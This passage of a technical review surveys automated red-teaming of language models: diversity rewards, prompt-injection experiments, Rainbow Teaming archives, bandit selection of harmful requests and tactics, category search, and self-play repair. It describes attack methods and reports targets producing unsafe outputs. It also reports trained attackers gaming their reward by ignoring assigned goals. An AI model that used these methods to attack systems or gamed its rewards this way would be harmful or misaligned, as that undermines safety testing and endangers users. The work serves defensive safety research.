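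| Asks in a fairly new way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Asks for a soup recipe | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

A sum gives all three the same score, while the product gives the second the highest. But a single score near zero brings the product close to zero whatever the other scores are, which leaves the attacker little to learn from, so the researchers limit the length penalty.

### Results on prompt injection

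In the first experiment, the attacker had to hide instructions in material that GPT-4 Turbo would read. The goals were harmless but irrelevant to the user's request, such as adding a link or answering in an unusual style. The attacker, about the size of GPT-3.5, trained on 4,664 examples that used web pages. The test used 1,102 examples in which the instructions appeared in the output of a software function.

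No general classifier can judge this task, because the same link may be right for one user and wrong for another, so the success score came entirely from each goal's own question. The table shows averages over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. Higher diversity scores mean more variety.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
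| Goal and example rewards, one attempt | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
| Repeated attempts | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
| Repeated attempts, style-only diversity | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, with little loss of overall diversity. The evidence for repeated attempts is weaker, because they did not raise average diversity and the differences in style diversity are small compared with the variation between runs. However, attackers trained with repeated attempts did become more varied from one attempt to the next.

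### Results on unsafe responses

The second experiment used 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals from the collection of human conversations. Here the researchers could add success-only training and the curiosity-driven method of Hong and colleagues as baselines. The success rate in the table is the share of responses that the Moderation API scored above 0.5.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
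|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Success-only reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Goal and example rewards, one attempt | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Repeated attempts | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| Repeated attempts, style-only diversity | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

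The full method, in the bottom row, produced attacks seven times as diverse as those from success-only training, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower. It also beat the curiosity baseline on both measures, though that baseline may have performed below its potential. The baseline used the weights suggested in the original paper, which worked badly on robust targets in other studies, and compared each attack only with those from the last ten batches. Its success rate also varied enormously between runs.

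The curiosity baseline's attacks looked fairly uniform when the researchers read them, despite the baseline's diversity score. The full method's scores may also be misleading, especially for style, because its attacker was trained on nearly the same measure used to score it.

### The attacker mostly ignored its goals

The Moderation API doesn't check whether the target failed in the requested way. When Beutel and colleagues used the goal-specific questions instead, the success rate was 0 for success-only training, 0.01 for the curiosity baseline, 0.15 for their attacker with one attempt, and 0.03 for the versions with repeated attempts. One attacker therefore caused unsafe responses 79% of the time but almost never caused the requested ones.

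The averaged success score explains much of this. An attack that gets a full score from the Moderation API but ignores its goal still gets 0.5. The researchers multiplied the four main scores so that a high score on one could not make up for a low score on another, but averaging allows this within the success score. They mention multiplying its two parts instead, which would have removed the reward for ignoring the goal but might also have left the attacker with almost no reward early in training.

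Repeated attempts may have made the problem worse because the example score covered only the first attempt. On later attempts, half of the success score was the only part of the reward that depended on the attacker's goal.

Further experiments, with one run per version, support this account. Adding the goal-specific questions without the example score barely improved diversity, while the example score improved it considerably. The variety in the second table therefore comes mostly from the attacker staying close to varied examples. The attacker did follow its goals in the prompt-injection experiment, where only the requested failure counted as a success.

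The researchers also report that results varied considerably between runs and were sensitive to the reward design. They warn that an attacker may learn to fool the grading model, although they have some informal evidence that narrow questions reduce this risk.

### Goals that were not in training

Ideally, a tester could name a new kind of failure and get working attacks without further training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from researchers at NVIDIA, tests how close an 8-billion-parameter attacker comes to this. The researchers trained it on 15 goals, mostly kinds of offensive text, and tested it on six others, including malicious code and references to nonexistent software packages, which ordinary safety classifiers seldom cover.

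For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a list of grading questions. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training instructions, so much of the variety was already in the attacker's input. During training, a language model judged the responses using the grading questions. For the unseen goals, the researchers instead used detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool, which mostly search for fixed patterns. The attacker hadn't trained against these detectors, so it couldn't have learned their weaknesses.

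| Goals | Judge at test time | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Language model | 33.9% | 85.0% |
| Not seen in training | Pattern detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The attacker improved on the unseen goals, but much less than on the training goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals. The 29.4% is the fairer estimate because the researchers chose that attacker using only the training goals. Success on some unseen goals peaked early and then fell while success on the training goals kept rising, which suggests that the attacker was becoming too specialised.

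These figures could be too high or too low because the detectors made errors. They missed code in some programming languages, and sometimes counted a response as a success when the target had refused the actual request and offered something related. On some unseen goals, both attackers scored zero because the generated instructions no longer matched what the detector checked for.

Training on many goals may have other benefits. In earlier tests with a single goal and a detector as the reward, the attacks were simpler and more often exploited the detector, for example by asking for a script without saying what it should do. But the later experiments changed the judge as well as the number of goals, so either change could explain the improvement.

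Having many goals did not make the attacks for each goal more varied. The researchers then tried a diversity reward for attacks that differed from a fixed set generated by the untrained model. In one set-up, this slightly reduced success on the training goals but raised success on unseen goals, and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. When they added the same reward to their best set-up, training collapsed and the attacker almost stopped succeeding. They had weighted success and diversity equally and lacked the resources to try other weights. Each result comes from a single run, so it isn't clear how often training would collapse.

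Because the reference set is fixed, the attacker could in principle earn this reward by repeating one prompt unlike everything in the set.

OpenAI's automated attacker, which trained on a much larger scale, achieved stronger results on new goals. It receives a goal suited to each situation, such as getting an agent to leak simulated private data, and can test drafts on the target before submitting its final attack. It outperformed human testers in scenarios whose goals and settings differed from those in its training. This shows that attackers can learn to handle new goals, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of varied goals from the effects of scale and testing drafts.

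## How does a search choose which kind of failure to look for next?

A goal-conditioned attacker still needs a way to choose its goals. Choosing them uniformly uses many attempts on failures the attacker can already cause, while always choosing the most promising goal makes the attacks repetitive again. Researchers have tried favouring goals that the attacker has seldom reached, goals for which the best known attack is still weak, and goals whose chance of success is uncertain. The choice among these rules can greatly change which failures the same search explores.

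### Setting rare goals more often

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, trained robots to set their own goals. The robot tries to reach a goal and records where it ended up. It then draws new goals from these records, with extra weight on places it has rarely been. If $q(s)$ is the estimated frequency of outcome $s$, each record of that outcome gets a weight of

$$w(s) = q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0.$$

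An outcome with true frequency $p(s)$ makes up that share of the records, so if the model estimates that frequency exactly, the outcome's share of the new goals is proportional to $p(s)^{1+\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ the weighting has no effect. At $\alpha = -1$ every recorded outcome immediately becomes an equally likely goal, but an outcome whose frequency the model badly underestimates can then take up most of the new goals. Values in between even out the goals more slowly but are less sensitive to such errors.

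In the earlier example, the airline's attacker causes failures about bereavement fares, missed connections and lost luggage with frequencies of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. At $\alpha = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, we raise each frequency to the power one half, which gives 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, and divide by their sum of 1.349. The three failures then make up about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07 of the new goals. The table repeats this step, assuming that the attacker always causes the failure it is asked for.

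| | Bereavement | Connections | Luggage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| After one step | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| After two steps | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| After three steps | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 1.07 |

Pong and colleagues prove that the goals approach an even spread if the estimated frequencies are exact. If the estimates are only roughly right, a mild enough weighting still raises the entropy. But the proof assumes that the outcomes are at least as varied as the goals. They point out that without this assumption, a policy could ignore its goals and stay in one place. The attacker that Beutel and colleagues trained to draw unsafe responses did much the same, so the assumption can easily fail in red-teaming. The proof also assumes that every outcome has some chance of occurring, but the search can't weight a failure that the attacker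 has never caused, because it has no record of it.

In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) use a more aggressive rule called MEGA. It draws 100 past outcomes at random, removes those the agent probably can't reach again, and sets the rarest of the rest as the next goal. In the airline example, a random draw of 100 past failures has a 63% chance of including at least one about luggage, so MEGA would choose luggage for 63% of its next goals, compared with 7% under Skew-Fit. Nearly all the other goals would be missed connections. Once the agent reaches its goal, it acts more randomly to look for something new nearby.

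The derivation explains why the rarest outcome is a sensible choice. Let $q$ be the distribution of outcomes that a goal would lead to, and $p$ the distribution of all past outcomes. When there are already many records, the goal that raises the entropy of the records fastest is the one with the largest

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + H(q).$$

This favours a goal whose results differ from past results and from each other. If the agent always reaches its goal exactly, $H(q)$ is zero and the divergence becomes $-\log p$ of the goal, which is largest for the rarest goal.

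On a simulated maze, MEGA needed almost 100 times fewer steps than the best earlier method. A rule that spread goals evenly over past outcomes, as Skew-Fit does, explored more slowly because most of its goals were in places the agent already knew. In a task where a robot arm stacked blocks, MEGA's performance began to deteriorate after about five million steps because the agent was setting goals off the edge of the table. A red-teaming version could similarly keep looking for a failure that the target model produced once by accident.

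Both papers test their rules on robots and mazes. The red-teaming methods below also aim to steer effort towards neglected goals, but none uses either formula. To apply the formulas to prompts, someone would have to decide what counts as one outcome. Pitis and colleagues suspect that MEGA did well largely because its goals were already meaningful, such as positions in a maze.

### An archive of attacks

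A search can instead keep an archive of the best attack found so far for each kind of failure, and try to improve the whole collection. The usual version is *MAP-Elites*, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes the algorithm as starting with a grid of cells and a few random solutions. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a stored solution, changes it slightly, scores the result and determines which cell it belongs to. The new solution goes into that cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution.

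The search therefore compares test cases only within a cell. If the airline's archive has one cell per topic, it keeps a luggage question that works 30% of the time even though the bereavement question works 60% of the time. An attacker trained on success alone would have dropped the luggage question.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought this method to red-teaming. Their main grid had ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, for 100 cells. No model needs training, because language models with written instructions do all the work. Each round has five steps:

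1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and pick a different cell as the destination.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt for the destination's risk category, then again for its attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send the new prompt to the target, and have a judge compare the response with the one drawn by the prompt already in the destination cell.
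5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more unsafe response.

The judge compares two responses instead of scoring them separately because a score can reach its maximum, after which the search can't recognise an improvement. A separate score $F$, the probability that a safety classifier assigns to "unsafe", only guides the choice of destination. The search favours cells with low scores, with a probability proportional to

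$$\exp\left(-\frac{F(z)}{\tau}\right)$$

for cell $z$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of the preference. At $\tau = 0.4$, for example, the search would pick a cell scoring 0.1 about seven times as often as one scoring 0.9.

A low score, though, can mean either that the search has neglected a cell or that the target resists that kind of attack well. MEGA is designed to screen out goals that the agent can't reach, but Rainbow Teaming's rule has no such screen, so it may keep returning to a cell where there is nothing to find.

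### How well Rainbow Teaming filled its grid

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and that 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages count only the best prompt in each cell, so they aren't comparable with success rates that count every attempt.

Samvelyan and colleagues found that rewriting prompts from other cells produced more successful archives than writing each new prompt from scratch or rewriting prompts only within their own cell. They measured coverage in a separate trivia test, where the search looked for questions the target would answer incorrectly and the grid sorted them by topic, question word and length. Rewriting old questions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when writing new ones from scratch, and the resulting questions shared less wording.

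A full grid can still be repetitive, because a single prompt may suit several categories. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search reused its best prompts across cells. The check prevented this while discarding only about a quarter of the rewritten prompts.

The method files each new prompt in the cell for the category and style that the rewriting model was asked to produce, and it also does not check that the prompt belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this partly because a classifier might misclassify prompts, and partly to stop the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories, which choosing the cell beforehand prevents. One of their two success measures checks the risk category of the response, but neither checks the style.

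### Training the target on the archive

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether the archive could help fix the model's weaknesses. They built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts from 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark fell by less than one percentage point.

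Then they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, and the new archive reached a success rate of 39%, down from the original 92%. The training had helped, but the first test made the model look safer than it was. The 300 test prompts came from the same procedure, grid and original target as the training prompts, and the model resisted almost all of them, whereas the second search could adapt to the retrained model. A developer who stopped after the first test would have badly underestimated the remaining risk, at least from an attacker able to run a new search.

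### Failures missing from the grid

One weakness of an archive is that someone has to choose its categories before the search begins. If the airline's grid lists topics and tones of voice, no cell represents the bot revealing another passenger's booking. The search might find that failure by chance, but nothing directs it there, and the grid has no separate place to record it. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later work could discover features and categories automatically. They also note that the size of the grid limits the number of prompts, although a tester can add categories or store several prompts in each cell.

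Filling the grid therefore gives little information about failures outside it. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) states this limit for its own 25-cell grid. *T-MAP* (2026), which uses an archive to test AI agents, measures the variety of actions, wording and meaning separately because it doesn't treat coverage as a definitive measure of diversity.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the grid with "species" of prompts, grouped by how compatible their texts are, and uses the links between them to decide which prompts to combine. Nobody has to list the categories beforehand, but two species may still expose the same fault.

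### A team of specialised attackers

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* keeps a fixed grid but uses it to train attackers, so it produces a set of models that can write new prompts rather than a single list of prompts. Besides the goals and relabelling described earlier, the method has two features that determine where it searches.

The first divides 11 attack styles among four attackers. Each attacker starts with a random share of the styles and trains only on those. Every 400 steps, the method checks which styles each attacker actually produces and reassigns them. The attackers take turns, each receiving the unclaimed style it produces most often, until every style is assigned. For example, an attacker that has drifted towards slang is assigned slang.

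The method also keeps a separate store of past attacks for each cell, and a new attack can replace only the weakest one in its own cell. This prevents one successful kind of attack from pushing out all the others, as can happen in an ordinary replay buffer. Training picks a cell first and then an attack from it.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* also tested two earlier archive methods on its 154-cell grid. Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66% of the cells, and Ruby Teaming, a successor with a memory of earlier attacks, filled 54% to 82%, compared with at least 96% for the full method. Rainbow Teaming was probably held back by starting with a plain collection of harmful requests, while the trained attackers started with a version that another attack method had already strengthened. Judges assigned every prompt to a cell, so a rewritten prompt no longer counted towards its intended cell if it missed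 the category or style.

The attackers were trained to score well on the same grid used to evaluate them, which gives them a further advantage. To check part of this, the researchers had a new model relabel the attack styles and recalculated the total score across all filled cells. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full method's total fell from 102 to 96 and the GFlowNet attacker's from 80 to 72, so the full method still led. But the model used in training still scored how unsafe each response was.

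Adding attackers seems to improve coverage only slightly. On Gemma-2-9B, two attackers covered 96% of the grid and eight covered 98%, although the total score rose from 91 to 100. In an earlier test on smaller targets, coverage improved both when the attackers had explicit goals and when each cell had its own store.

### Asking who would write the prompt

A tester can also widen the search by changing who the attacker pretends to be. Deng and colleagues start from *RainbowPlus*, which rewrites prompts by risk category and attack style, and add a *persona*, a short description of an invented expert red-teamer or ordinary user. The tester can fix one persona for the whole run or have a language model invent a new one for each prompt. With new personas, a model scores how well the old and new ones suit the prompt, and the rewrite uses the better match.

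Each version ran for 200 rounds, with ten rewritten prompts per round. The table includes the share of rounds with at least one success, which measures breadth better than the overall success rate does.

| Version | Success rate | Rounds with a success | One minus Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 11% | 44% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 60% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 78% | 0.51 |
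| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 45% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 47% | 0.62 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 46% | 0.67 |

The historical revisionist persona succeeded most often, but much of that success may come from setting requests in the past, which was already an effective attack style without any persona. Invented experts seem to be the best compromise, since they doubled the baseline success rate without reducing variety in wording. However, they produced at least one success in only 47% of rounds, compared with 44% without personas. Most of the extra successes therefore came in rounds that already had one, so the experts may not have made many new combinations of risk and style succeed.

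GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, so all three roles share its blind spots. Deng and colleagues warn that the personas can be stereotypes and don't reproduce what real people with those backgrounds would try. The personas still have an advantage over the original grid, because nobody has to list them in advance.

### Learning which instructions to combine

A longer fixed list restricts the search less, but it also makes random search less efficient. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that earlier researchers collected from the internet. One request and two tactics can be combined in more than eight trillion ways. WildTeaming, the earlier method that used this collection, chose its combinations at random.

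Zymet and colleagues treat the choice as a *bandit problem*, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. In each trial, their method draws 500 random combinations, and a small neural network estimates each one's chance of success and the uncertainty of that estimate. The method then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centered on the estimate, with a spread set by the uncertainty. It gives the highest-scoring combination to the attacker as instructions and trains the network on the judge's verdict before the next trial. After a success, the method never uses that exact combination again.

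This procedure, *Thompson sampling*, sometimes chooses options with low estimated success rates because those estimates are uncertain. Suppose the network predicts that bereavement questions will succeed 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and luggage questions 30% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The luggage question draws the higher score about 16% of the time. If more trials confirm the 30% estimate and its standard deviation shrinks to 0.05, this probability falls to less than one in a million. Skew-Fit would keep choosing luggage questions as long as luggage failures were rare, but a bandit rarely chooses them once trials have shown that another kind of question works better.

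Zymet and colleagues control this with a setting that widens or narrows the bell curves. They compared an exploring version with wide curves, an exploiting version with narrow ones, and random combination, running each for 10,000 trials. The table shows the results against Llama-3-70B.

| Method | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
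| Random combination | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Exploring bandit | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Exploiting bandit | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The exploiting bandit succeeded nearly three times as often as the exploring one but used fewer different requests, reusing each about four times on average. The exploring bandit is better for a tester who wants breadth. It beat random combination on both successes and different requests, and its attacks were about as different from one another. The pattern was the same against the other two targets.

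The exploiting bandit kept trying different tactics, and its successes included 2,933 of them. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the targets' safeguards depend more on the subject of a request than on the tactic. They also found that a bandit trained on one target beat random combination on another without retraining, so some of what it learned applied to both models.

On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the exploiting bandit eventually succeeded on all 400 against Mistral-7B and on 93% against Llama-3-70B. It had up to 150 attempts per request, and the figures for rival methods came from an earlier paper, so the comparison with those methods is less informative than the one with random combination. The eight trillion possible combinations use only attacks that people had already documented, so Zymet and colleagues see value in methods that invent tactics from scratch.

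### Searching over descriptions of ordinary queries

Most of these methods produce prompts that only a hostile user would write. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for ordinary queries that cause bad behaviour. They search over *categories*, which are descriptions such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Finding a category that often causes failures is more useful than finding one unusual prompt, because real users may send many queries that fit the description.

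The search was built from 1.4 million public queries. A language model listed ten attributes of each, covering topic, tone, style and format. Training on this data produced one model that writes realistic categories and another that writes realistic queries for a given category. For each principle the target should follow, such as not being sexist, a separate reward model scores how badly a response breaks it. A category's score is the average over 16 queries.

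*Category-level reinforcement learning* trains only the model that writes categories, not the one that writes queries. Training can therefore push the categories towards failures without making the queries unnatural. The reward is the highest score in a category instead of the average. The researchers found that this led to categories with better average scores, possibly because one bad response is an early sign that a category is worth refining.

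*Query-category iteration* searches without training a model. It keeps the five queries that have drawn the worst responses and asks a strong language model what they have in common. The answer becomes a new category. The method then tries queries that match only some of that category's attributes, along with queries from random categories, and updates its set of five.

For example, suppose the five worst queries to the airline's bot all mention a family event, concern a flight already taken and ask for a short answer. The method tries each attribute alone, in pairs and all together. If asking for a short answer makes no difference, queries that don't ask for one will enter the top five, and the next description will probably leave that attribute out. These searches settle quickly on whatever they find first, so Rahn and colleagues run 15 at once from different starting points.

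### What the category searches found

Rahn and colleagues applied the methods to seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-4.1-Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, using 12 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The numerical comparison covers all 12 principles for Llama and three of them for three other models. Each run sent 102,400 queries to the target. The next table shows the score of the best category found for GPT-4.1-Mini, averaged over three runs. Higher scores mean worse behaviour, and scores are comparable only within a row.

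| Behaviour to avoid | Random categories | Category-level reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocating AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Supporting illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both methods beat random search for every model and principle tested. Query-category iteration improved faster, so it is the better choice with a small budget. With the full budget, reinforcement learning found the higher-scoring category in seven of the twelve model-principle pairs, but it did worse on religious discrimination for all four models.

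These scores measure only the worst category, so they don't show how many different problems a search found. They also come from the same reward models that guided the search, and the search may have learned to exploit those models' mistakes.

The examples are easier to interpret. To produce them, Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 offered sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses. GPT-4.1-Mini included illegal weapons in lists of prison survival tools, though one of the three sample responses recommended mental resilience and trustworthy relationships. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested serious crimes when asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal.

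Some failures depended on a combination of attributes that a designer would be unlikely to put in a grid. For example, Llama was much more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a query about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Searching over free descriptions can reveal new combinations that lead a model to break one of the 12 principles, but the list of principles is fixed, so the method would miss a kind of harm that none of them covers.

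A category also matters more when people send queries that fit it more often. Each extra attribute makes a category rarer, so one with four very specific attributes may match few real queries. Public collections of queries give a rough idea of how common a category is, but a developer would need traffic from its own service to estimate the number of failures.

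## Does a target that keeps changing keep the attacker exploring?

Testers can also widen the search by changing the target. If they fix the failures an attacker has found, those failures stop earning a reward and the attacker has to look for others. This has worked well when the attacker starts over after each fix and the tester keeps the attacks from every round. The evidence is mixed when the attacker and target train together, and in some studies the attacker still settled into a narrower range of attacks.

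### What a repair does to the reward

Under a KL penalty, lowering the reward for one attack raises the best policy's probability of using the others. Suppose the airline's bot invents a rule when answering 60% of bereavement questions and 30% of questions on each of three other topics. At $\beta = 0.1$, 87% of the best policy's questions are about bereavement and 4% are about each other topic. If a repair cuts the bereavement failure rate to 5% and changes nothing else, those shares become 3% and 32%.

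The effect depends on how far the repair generalises. If the bot learns only the exact questions in its training data, the attacker can keep using the bereavement question by rewording it. If the bot learns to refuse every question about refunds, the attacker loses all four rewards, but the bot becomes useless.

In *periodic repair*, the attacker trains against a fixed target, and then the tester fine-tunes the target on the attacks found. In *co-training*, both sides learn during the same run, and the target earns a reward for resisting. Researchers often call this *self-play*, especially when one model plays both roles. Co-training responds to new attacks sooner, but the two sides can cycle through the same attacks and defenses. For example, a bot that learns to answer luggage questions may forget what it learned about bereavement fares, and the attacker can then return to its old question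 about fares. Periodic repair can avoid this by training the target on every attack collected so far.

### Repair, restart, repeat

*Active Attacks* adds periodic repair to GFlowNet training, which aims to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the attacker against the current target and keep every prompt that the judge scores above a threshold.
2. Instruct the target to refuse each prompt collected so far, and record the refusals.
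3. Fine-tune the target on those prompts and refusals.
4. Return the attacker to its starting weights and empty its replay buffer.

After the last round, a final attacker learns to imitate the prompts from all the rounds.

A specialised attacker rarely tries anything else, so without a restart it would be slow to find that luggage questions now work best. Restarting it restores the reference model's original variety, and it can't settle on the easiest failures again because the target no longer makes them.

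The investigator agents described earlier also started afresh each round, but they lost reward for writing prompts that earlier investigators would probably have written. Here the attacker loses reward because the target has been repaired, so a new wording of an old attack earns nothing if the repair covers it, however unusual the wording is.

The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker and four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared the method with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker, including the refitting stage, and gave both the same number of reward queries. They then fine-tuned copies of each target to refuse 1,024 prompts from one method and attacked those copies with the other.

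Ordinary GFlowNet attacks succeeded only 0.07% of the time against copies of the target trained on prompts from *Active Attacks*, while *Active Attacks* prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against copies trained on the GFlowNet prompts. The paper's headline gain of more than 400-fold is the ratio of these two rates. The 31.28% is more informative than the ratio, which is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero.

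The next table shows how well the copies resisted attacks from all the methods tested, averaged over the four targets.

| Source of the training prompts | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with periodic repair | 99.7% |

The researchers also used prompts found on the smallest target to fine-tune nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Those models then resisted 97% to 99% of attacks. When fine-tuned on ordinary GFlowNet prompts instead, eight of the nine resisted only 56% to 91%, although the ninth resisted nearly all of them.

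Repairing the target added 1 hour 18 minutes to a training run of 22 hours 34 minutes, or about 6%. But the tester must be able to fine-tune the target, which an outsider usually can't do with a commercial model.

### Did the attacks cover more kinds of harm?

The researchers noticed that prompts could have a high mean embedding distance and still concentrate on a few kinds of harm. They therefore added *categorical distance*, which is 0 for two prompts that the judge places in the same harm category and 1 otherwise. For a large set, the average is

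$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of prompts in category $c$. It is the chance that two prompts drawn at random belong to different categories. An attacker that asks about bereavement 97% of the time and each of three other topics 1% of the time scores 0.06, while one that asks about all four equally scores 0.75.

The GFlowNet attacker and the one with a novelty reward did fairly well on embedding distance but poorly on categorical distance. Periodically repairing the target raised categorical distance while keeping the success rate high. Diversity grew with each round and levelled off after about five rounds. This may be because few new kinds of failure remained, or because the attacker couldn't reach the rest.

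Periodic repair also improved cross-play results for the two other reinforcement learning methods, so the benefit isn't specific to GFlowNets. With a different judge, the gains over the ordinary GFlowNet were modest. The success rate rose from 82% to 87% and the mean embedding distance from 0.47 to 0.53, with considerable variation between runs.

The main comparison introduces the repairs and the restarts together, so it can't show how much each contributes. It also rewards refusal, because a target that refused everything would resist every attack. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but these don't measure refusals of harmless requests. Such refusals matter here because some of the sample prompts are just questions about whether a hurtful attitude is wrong, which a good assistant should be able to answer.

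### One model playing both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a single model as both attacker and target. The method, Self-RedTeam, starts with a list of harmful and harmless requests. As attacker, the model rewrites a request to make it harder to handle. It then answers the rewritten request as defender. In each role it can reason before writing, and the other role never sees that reasoning.

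A separate judge decides whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The target earns one reward for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each reward is worth 1, the target gets the scores below, and the attacker gets the negative of each.

| Request | Response | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
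| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 |

Refusing everything is a poor strategy for the target, because the attacker can respond with harmless requests that look suspicious. Both roles are also rewarded for using the right format, and the attacker is rewarded for preserving the intent of the original request.

### What the safety guarantee assumes

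Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified version of this game, in which an unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. They prove that if the two players reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the target responds safely to every prompt.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one prompt still gets an unsafe response. An attacker that always wrote this prompt would keep the target's score at −1, so the target's score at equilibrium can be no higher than −1. But the target could score at least 0 by refusing everything. It could therefore improve by switching strategies, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

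The proof assumes that refusals never score below zero and that unsafe responses always do. In the table above, a harmful answer to a harmless request scores 0, the same as a refusal. The proof applies to those scores only if the reward for avoiding harm is larger than the reward for refusing correctly. "Safe" also means only that the reward model rates the response as safe.

The larger gap is that training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem describes where a sufficiently thorough search would end, but the attacker's search may not be that thorough. The target learns only from the prompts that the attacker writes, so if the attacker never asks about lost luggage, training will do little to improve the target's answers on that topic.

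In the experiments, the target eventually gave harmless responses to nearly all prompts from the attacker it trained against. A separate method that spreads an attack over several turns of conversation still succeeded on 62% to 80% of its test goals, depending on the model, down from 76% to 88% before training. The training game has only one turn, so the target never faced multi-turn attacks in it.

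### More varied than an attacker with a fixed target

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed target. In the latest version of their paper, they reported that the self-play attacker's prompts were 17.8% more diverse than that attacker's, measured by embedding similarity. They reported 21.8% in an earlier version.

GPT-4o also sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker with a fixed target used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 for the fixed-target attacker and 4.6 for the self-play attacker. This is stronger evidence than the embedding score, because rewording a prompt shouldn't change its tactic.

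The self-play attacks were also much less predictable to the original model. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of novelty, but awkward or garbled text would also be hard to predict.

The changing target may not be what made the attacks more diverse, for two reasons. First, the self-play model also trained as a defender, using the same weights, which could have kept its attacks from narrowing. Second, the diversity scores cover all generated attacks, including failed ones. By the end, the self-play attacker rarely succeeded against its own target, while the other attacker still succeeded often, so some of the additional variety may come from failed attacks.

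Private reasoning also made a large difference. Without it, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, even less varied than attacks on a fixed target, so in this experiment a changing target was not enough by itself to keep the attacker exploring.

### Many targets at once

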